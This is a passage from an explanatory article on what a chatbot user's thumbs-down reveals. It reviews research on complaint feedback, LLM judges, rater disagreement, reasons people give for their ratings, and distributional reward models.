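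General rationales, which mention broad qualities such as clarity or directness, worked faster than detailed ones. This fits a theorem in the paper, whose guarantee is strongest when a rationale contains little information beyond which answer won. Diagnosis, however, requires that extra information. If falsehood, unclarity and tone were equally likely causes, naming the right one would add about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) to the verdict. Under the theorem, those bits are irrelevant because they don't help predict the winner. A rationale that is good for training may therefore be nearly useless for finding out what went wrong.

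### Complaints in the next message

Some users complain in their next message to the chatbot instead of in a comment box. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public conversation datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. They sorted negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out a problem, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. These categories describe the form of a complaint rather than its cause, so "that's wrong" and "that's confusing" would both count as pointing out a problem.

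The researchers then asked whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that someone complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each question that had led to a complaint. For one, it saw only the user's question. For the other, it also saw the old answer and the complaint. The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind and tested them on two benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users. Higher scores are better on both:

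| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four scores on MT-Bench but lowered all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

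Other explanations are possible. The answers written with the complaint in view were also written with the old, often poor answer in view, so the comparison changes two things at once. The new answers may have inherited some of the old one's weaknesses. Some of the "complaints" in the training data were also probably not complaints. Judged by the researchers' labels, only 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the real feedback.

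### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be much use. They planted errors in answers so that they would know what was wrong with each one. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic, and had Gemini-3-Flash make four faulty copies of each. One copy swapped a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic. The rest of each answer stayed as close to the original as possible.

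Gemini-3-Flash also wrote short, casual complaints at three levels of detail. For a swapped cause and effect, the levels might be "Nope", "I think you mixed up cause and effect" and "Other way round, X causes Y". Two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers. These are the percentages of errors they repaired, according to a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro:

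| Feedback | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down, so a reason adds roughly the difference between it and the third row, which is 3 points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller one. The smaller model gains much more, 15 points, from also getting the solution. The middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 answers per model. The appendix gives somewhat different figures for the larger model, 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% with a bare complaint and 90.9% with the problem named. By those figures, a reason would add 6 points.

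In both sets of figures, the larger model, instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies, repaired more than four fifths of the errors without seeing a user's complaint. For errors like these, a company with a good model could find most of the errors in its stored answers by asking the model to check them, so the user's reason matters mainly for the ones the model misses.

All four kinds of planted error are faults of content. The experiment doesn't include answers that are true but hard to follow or rude, and the value of a reason could be quite different for those. A model can check whether water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, but it can't tell from the jargon answer that this particular user has never heard of gelatinisation. A reason such as "What is gelatinisation?" might therefore help far more than a correction the model could have made unaided.

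The team also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They used Gemini-3-Flash to keep only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and its instructions gave "I don't like your tone" as an example of feedback to discard. The filter removed about half of the complaints, some of which may have come from readers who couldn't follow an answer that others would have understood. This filtering makes sense for training a general model, but it discards much of the evidence about faults that depend on the reader.

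On the remaining complaints, feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. "Repaired" here has the weaker meaning that the new answer did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two versions came from a model that had seen the complaint. Human annotators also agreed much less with the automatic verdicts on these cases than on the planted errors (0.24 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

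### Why a repair can lose

If feedback helps models fix errors, why did earlier comparisons find so little benefit? Don-Yehiya and colleagues put much of the blame on the judges. They selected cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision without it had not, and asked Gemini-3.1-Pro which answer was better:

| Source of the problem and model that revised the answer | Repaired answer preferred | Unrepaired answer preferred | Tie |
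|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini-3-Flash | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaint, Gemini-3-Flash | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaint, Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge usually detected the errors when nothing else differed, preferring o3's original answers to the faulty copies at least 96% of the time. But revision also changes other things. Without feedback, Gemini-3-Flash made more of its changes to tone, concision and formatting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge preferred this polish to a correction. Presentation seems to have hidden errors in content, as with the assertive texts that fooled crowdworkers.

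Polish may be only part of the explanation, because the cases in the first row are also the hardest, with errors that Gemini-3-Flash couldn't fix by itself. In a further test, that model judged pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B. It picked the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it would have needed feedback. A judge is apparently less reliable on the errors for which users' feedback is most valuable. The problem may also depend on which model revises the answers, since the judge picked the repaired answer 95% of the time in a small test with GPT-OSS-20B.

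This weakens one of the results from Liu and colleagues. They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer, and on the LMSYS data the one written with the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the reward model was given the complaint. Some of those losses may have been real improvements that the reward model missed. It is less clear that bad judging explains the lower WildBench scores, which come from trained models answering new questions that nobody had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Both teams could be right if a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to but is little help in answering other questions.

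### Sorting failures in programming

A failed programming test is ambiguous in much the same way as a thumbs-down, even though pass-or-fail tests seem to offer a way around unreliable judges. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training coding agents on tasks taken from real software projects. When an agent's program fails, the program may be wrong, the task description may have been too vague to follow, or the tests may check for something that wasn't in the description.

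The team built an AI reviewer that explores each project and labels these last two problems separately. Its labels matched human annotators' well on whether the description was clear (91% on F1, a measure that counts both false alarms and misses) and somewhat less well on whether the tests fitted it (81%). Faulty tasks were unusually common among those a model never solved. Training without the faulty tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. In this setting, it was worth finding out why an attempt failed, because some of the failures weren't the program's fault.

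The Qwen Team also uses feedback from people who work with its coding agents, including their messages and behaviour. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. This is more encouraging than the results from Liu and colleagues, but the gains come from the feedback as a whole, so we can't tell how much the users' stated reasons contributed. The team also notes that people often can't say everything they want until they see a result that gets it wrong, so a complaint may describe a wish that the user formed only on reading the answer.

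### Is the stated reason the real one?

A person can write a sincere reason that had little to do with their rating. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known argument for this in a 1977 review of many experiments. In one, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone asked about it denied that it had mattered.

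In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance more irritating, and believed that these had lowered their opinion of him. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, which indicates that the students found them irritating because they disliked him, a halo effect. A user who resented the remark about children in the condescending pasta answer might likewise believe, and report, that the explanation was confusing.

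Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Other psychologists thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that a participant who sees only one version can't know how the other would have affected them. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are thinking during a task, but less accurately when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that if the shoppers in the stockings study worked from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed no worse, they were right to deny that position itself had influenced them.

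More recent experiments suggest that the way people are questioned matters. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice and justified a choice they hadn't made. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but first used a careful interview to help some participants recall how they had decided. Those participants noticed the swap 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. People may know more about their reasons than they give in response to a quick question, such as a text box under a chatbot's answer.

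The Nvidia justifications could have the same weakness. HelpSteer2 raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues say that better models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whatever they read last. If raters did favour the later response, they would be unlikely to give that as a reason. The team also found that only 5.9% of justifications discuss stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and takes this as a sign that raters concentrated on substance. But this is weak evidence that style had little influence, because the raters knew they were supposed to judge substance, and the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive texts presumably didn't think they were rewarding assertiveness.

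Some reasons are more trustworthy than others. "I don't know what saturation temperature means" describes the reader's own knowledge, and readers are usually right about that. "I gave a thumbs-down because of the jargon" is a claim about what caused the rating, the kind Nisbett and Wilson questioned. A company could test that claim with a plain rewrite like the one described in the last section.

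## What does disagreement among raters reveal about the cause?

If a user gives no reason for a thumbs-down, or one that can't be trusted, a company could show the same answer to other people. Whether they agree is only some evidence of the cause. Unanimous rejection makes it more likely that the answer is false, because the facts are the same for everybody, while a split makes a fault of style more likely, because tastes differ. But errors often split raters too, and people can all reject an answer for reasons other than falsehood.

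The invented numbers from the second section show how much the inference takes for granted. Take the answers in World 1 whose only fault is either a falsehood or unclarity. A falsehood makes each rater give a thumbs-down with probability 0.6, and unclarity does so with probability 0.4. If three people rate each answer independently, they will react as follows:

| Fault | All three reject it | They split | Nobody rejects it |
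|---|---|---|---|
| False | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Unclear | 6% | 72% | 22% |

Falsehood and unclear writing split the raters equally often, so a split is no evidence for either. In World 1, unanimous rejection raises the probability of falsehood among these answers from 31% to 60%. In World 2, where the two faults are swapped, it lowers that probability from 69% to 40%. Unanimous rejection therefore points to falsehood only if people react more consistently to falsehoods than to unclear writing, and adding raters can't establish that without some check on the answers themselves.

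### What divides raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what raters disagree about, using individual judgements from two datasets whose judgements had previously been public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were crowdworkers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately, and the team inferred preferences from the difference in scores. Wang and colleagues had dropped about 10% of the HelpSteer2 samples because raters disagreed too much, and Zhang and colleagues restored them.

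They call a pair's preferences diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. This describes 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten sources of disagreement. A pair could have several:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
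|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

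Style is clearly the main source of disagreement, which supports half of the tempting inference. The jargon answer about pasta would belong under technical level. In the example for that category, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wants it explained. One answer brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other uses simpler language. Raters with different backgrounds can reasonably disagree about which is better.

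These percentages are rough. Three of the researchers independently labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, at 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, it was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small, so any of the larger figures could easily be off by several points.

A bigger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. Most pairs of answers differ in length, including pairs that raters agree on, so a difference in length may not be what divided the raters. To measure how strongly a split points to style, someone would also have to label pairs that raters agreed on and compare the two groups.

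### Why errors divide people too

Errors contributed to between a seventh and a quarter of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues explain that errors can be hard to detect and that people who notice one may differ about how much it matters. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group, a problem in abstract algebra. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows the subject would reject it, but one who doesn't might see a confident answer that names a real algorithm.

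People may agree more about correctness than about presentation. Even before Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions and removed unreliable raters, agreement among the HelpSteer2 raters was 0.47 for correctness and 0.17 for coherence. But correctness in HelpSteer2 includes completeness, and when crowdworkers marked factual errors separately for Hosking and colleagues, they agreed least about those.

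Experts can also disagree about substance. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case, and only 2.4% came from some doctors being stricter than others.

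Much of the explainable disagreement came from the question rather than the answer. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain. Similarly, if someone asks why pasta "takes longer" without mentioning that they are in the mountains, some raters might think the answer misses the point. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

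Raters can all reject a true answer because it is unclear. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The pressure, being what boiling depends on, is less, which it does sooner, so longer." The physics behind this may be right, but everyone would give it a thumbs-down. Raters can also all accept the same falsehood, as they often did when it was stated assertively.

When raters disagree about a pair, both answers may be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether AI answers were acceptable and justify each verdict in writing. For each of 107 questions, three people judged three answers. A majority accepted at least two of the answers for 79% of the questions, so an answer could lose a comparison and still satisfy most people. The researchers chose questions on which values and backgrounds matter, so the share would presumably be lower for factual questions,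 such as those about boiling water. But even a date can depend on the reader's point of view. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both years can be acceptable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence.

### When experts and novices share a reward model

Disagreement also affects what a model learns from ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a rating but isn't among the reward model's inputs. This could be the rater's expertise, mood or idea of what the rating is for.

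Suppose 40% of raters are experts, who mind falsehoods but not jargon, and 60% are novices, who mind jargon but can't spot the falsehood. The numbers show how much each group likes three answers:

| Answer | Experts | Novices | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, with jargon | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Plain and false | −5 | 0 | −2 |

The false answer is the worst on average, but the 60% of raters who are novices prefer it to the jargon answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the alternatives. If people with no preference split their votes evenly, the plain, true answer wins an average of 75% of the vote against the other two, the false answer 45% and the jargon answer 30%.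 The reward model therefore ranks the jargon answer last. Thumbs ratings would produce the same order if people gave a thumbs-down to anything below zero, because 60% of raters would reject the jargon answer and 40% the false one.

The reward model has learned how many people object but not how strongly. If experts rated the false answer −1 instead of −5, its average would be −0.4, which is better than the jargon answer's, but every comparison would have the same result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The ranking also depends on who the raters are. If 60% of them were experts, the false answer would come last.

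Both faulty answers would divide this group, so treating disagreement as a sign of a style issue would misdiagnose both. Knowing which raters are experts would help a lot. If only experts reject an answer, it may contain an error that novices missed, and if only novices reject it, it may be too technical. MultiPref allows this comparison because it includes expert and ordinary raters for every pair, along with their judgments of which answer was more truthful.

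Without such information, ignoring the disagreement can harm a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting.

### Predicting a range of reactions

An ordinary reward model often scores two answers nearly as far apart when raters disagree about which is better as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the combined helpfulness scores. It scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. When most raters called the pair a tie, the average gap was 0.86.

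Training on every rater's vote, instead of the majority's choice, still loses some information about disagreement. A model that gives each answer a single score can represent a split vote between two answers only by moving their scores closer together. An answer that half the raters love and half hate then looks the same as one that everybody finds mediocre.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards, building on a method by Siththaranjan and colleagues. For each answer it gives a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which describes how far individual reactions spread around the mean. For two answers, A and B, training then takes three steps:

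1. The model works out a bell curve for how much more a rater likes A than B. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The last term allows for people's tendency to react similarly to similar answers, and ρ is larger when more raters called the pair a tie.
2. Fixed cut-offs divide the curve into verdicts. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters giving that verdict.
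3. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted shares match the real ones.

Suppose A is better by 0.5 points on average. These are the predicted verdicts if the bell curve for the difference is narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5, or wide, with a standard deviation of 2:

| Verdict | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
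| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

A single-score model would learn much the same small advantage for A whether raters mildly agree on A or are really divided, but the distributional model can tell these cases apart. The graded verdicts are important here because plain choices between A and B can't determine both the mean and the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proved this.

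The team also tried a model that predicts what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If the model predicts half 1s and half 5s, the result is 0.25, and if it predicts all 3s, the result is 0. This version is closer to what a company would need to interpret a thumbs-down, because it works on one answer at a time.

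The researchers tested the models with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that divided raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.458 | 0.482 |
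| Bradley-Terry, all raters' choices | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beats a Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16 on each dataset, and the version with a mean and spread picked the preferred answer as well as the Bradley-Terry models did. But a score of 0.648 is still far from reliable for identifying divided pairs. If 15% of pairs are strongly divided, as in HelpSteer2, and the model's scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, catching half of the divided pairs would also mean flagging about 30% of the others, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged pairs would be divided.

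A single bell curve is also a poor description of two opposing camps, such as the experts and novices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposite extremes, and its models predict distributions that can have several peaks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions so that the share of functions favouring each answer matches the share of raters who favour it. This doesn't require knowing who the raters are. One function might penalise jargon and another falsehoods, but someone would have to work out which was which.

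#### Detecting that raters used different standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use predicted distributions to test a whole dataset for hidden context. They calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

A value near 1 means that the answers account for most of the differences in reward, while a low value means that much depends on factors unavailable to the model.

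Researchers tested for mixed standards in Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For a model that predicts a mean and a spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without indicating which standard each rater had used. A company might see a similar drop if some of its raters penalised falsehood and others penalised jargon. It would learn that its ratings mixed different standards, but not what those standards were.

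### Separating mistakes from differences of taste

Some disagreement among raters arises because the same person may answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability q. Ignoring ties, the same person's two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Four people with the same preference would then all agree only 41% of the time. Those comparisons concerned how a chatbot uses its memory of the user, and they may have been unusually close. Still, some of the splits that Zhang and colleagues attribute to style could come from this kind of inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect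 Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some raters have no preference until they are asked for one.

Asking raters to explain their labels and then check one another's explanations can help show why they disagree. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had given it later rejected all their own reasons for it.

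In one case, four raters read a text saying that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprint, and judged the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater initially decided that the claim followed from the text but later rejected that reasoning. Two others had pointed out that the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their reasons.

By this standard, 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one error. Agreement between raters rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that raters no longer stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons most other raters accepted. Even then, pairs had an average of 1.28 valid labels, so some disagreement was legitimate. These pairs came from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed, so errors may be less common elsewhere.

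The same procedure could work for chatbot answers. Suppose one rater approves of the false pasta answer and another rejects it because "water boils at a lower temperature up there". After reading the objection, the first rater might withdraw their approval, which would show that the approval was a mistake. If a novice objects to "saturation temperature" in an answer, a physicist could accept that as a good reason for a novice to dislike the answer and still like it. Both ratings would then stand, which would suggest that the answer is unclear to some readers.

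People don't always catch their own mistakes. Of the "neither" labels that failed one of the checks, 60% failed only because other raters rejected the reasons. But other raters can be wrong too, since a majority may share a misconception about boiling water. The work is also slow, with each rater spending about three minutes on a pair in the first round and nearly two in the second.

*EVADE* (2025) tries to reduce this effort by having a language model generate and validate the explanations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data and found that the four raters differed in how often they used each label, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from lasting habits. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical model that divides the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the rater's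 general bias, situational noise and "relational alignment" (roughly, how a particular rater relates to a particular item). In the pasta case, a hard-to-check claim would count as difficulty, a slip of the finger as noise, and a novice's trouble with jargon as relational alignment.

What researchers find depends on which disagreements they count as legitimate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats differences as legitimate when raters agree on which answer is better but not on how good each one is. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, study disagreements about which answer is better, and they attribute most of them to legitimate differences.

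How raters read might also give clues. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved through pairs of answers. Rereading was associated with agreement, and longer, back-and-forth reading paths with disagreement. Raters often stopped before the end of the answer they rejected, so they could have missed something relevant, although reading less of an answer wasn't associated with more disagreement in this dataset.

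### Working with one thumbs-down

A single thumbs-down can't show disagreement, so a company would have to collect more ratings or predict how other people would react. Prediction is difficult even for capable language models. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with up to 671 billion parameters what proportion of raters would prefer a given answer in HelpSteer2. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the type of model and prompt, and the best single result was 0.23.

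Models trained to reason about problems with one right answer did worse than ordinary chat models where people strongly disagreed. In a small sample of cases from other datasets, the reasoning models usually treated the rating instructions as if everyone would apply them the same way. Disagreement between doctors was also hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUROC of only 0.58 using features such as answer length, and did no better than chance using numerical representations of the full text.

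Even when a model accurately predicts that raters will disagree, the cause may be neither a false answer nor an unclear one. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' questions, and read the top 50. For 21 prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and another eight prompts had several valid readings. The model's predictions can help find questions that a benchmark may score unfairly, but they don't separate false answers from unclear ones.

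Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of users will dislike a pasta answer, and one user gives it a thumbs-down. That user could be an expert who noticed a falsehood or a novice who was confused by jargon, and the two groups are similar in size. Knowing that the user is a novice would make jargon a much more likely cause, and checking the physics could show whether the answer contained a falsehood. The company could learn the user's background from earlier conversations or by asking whether the words were familiar.
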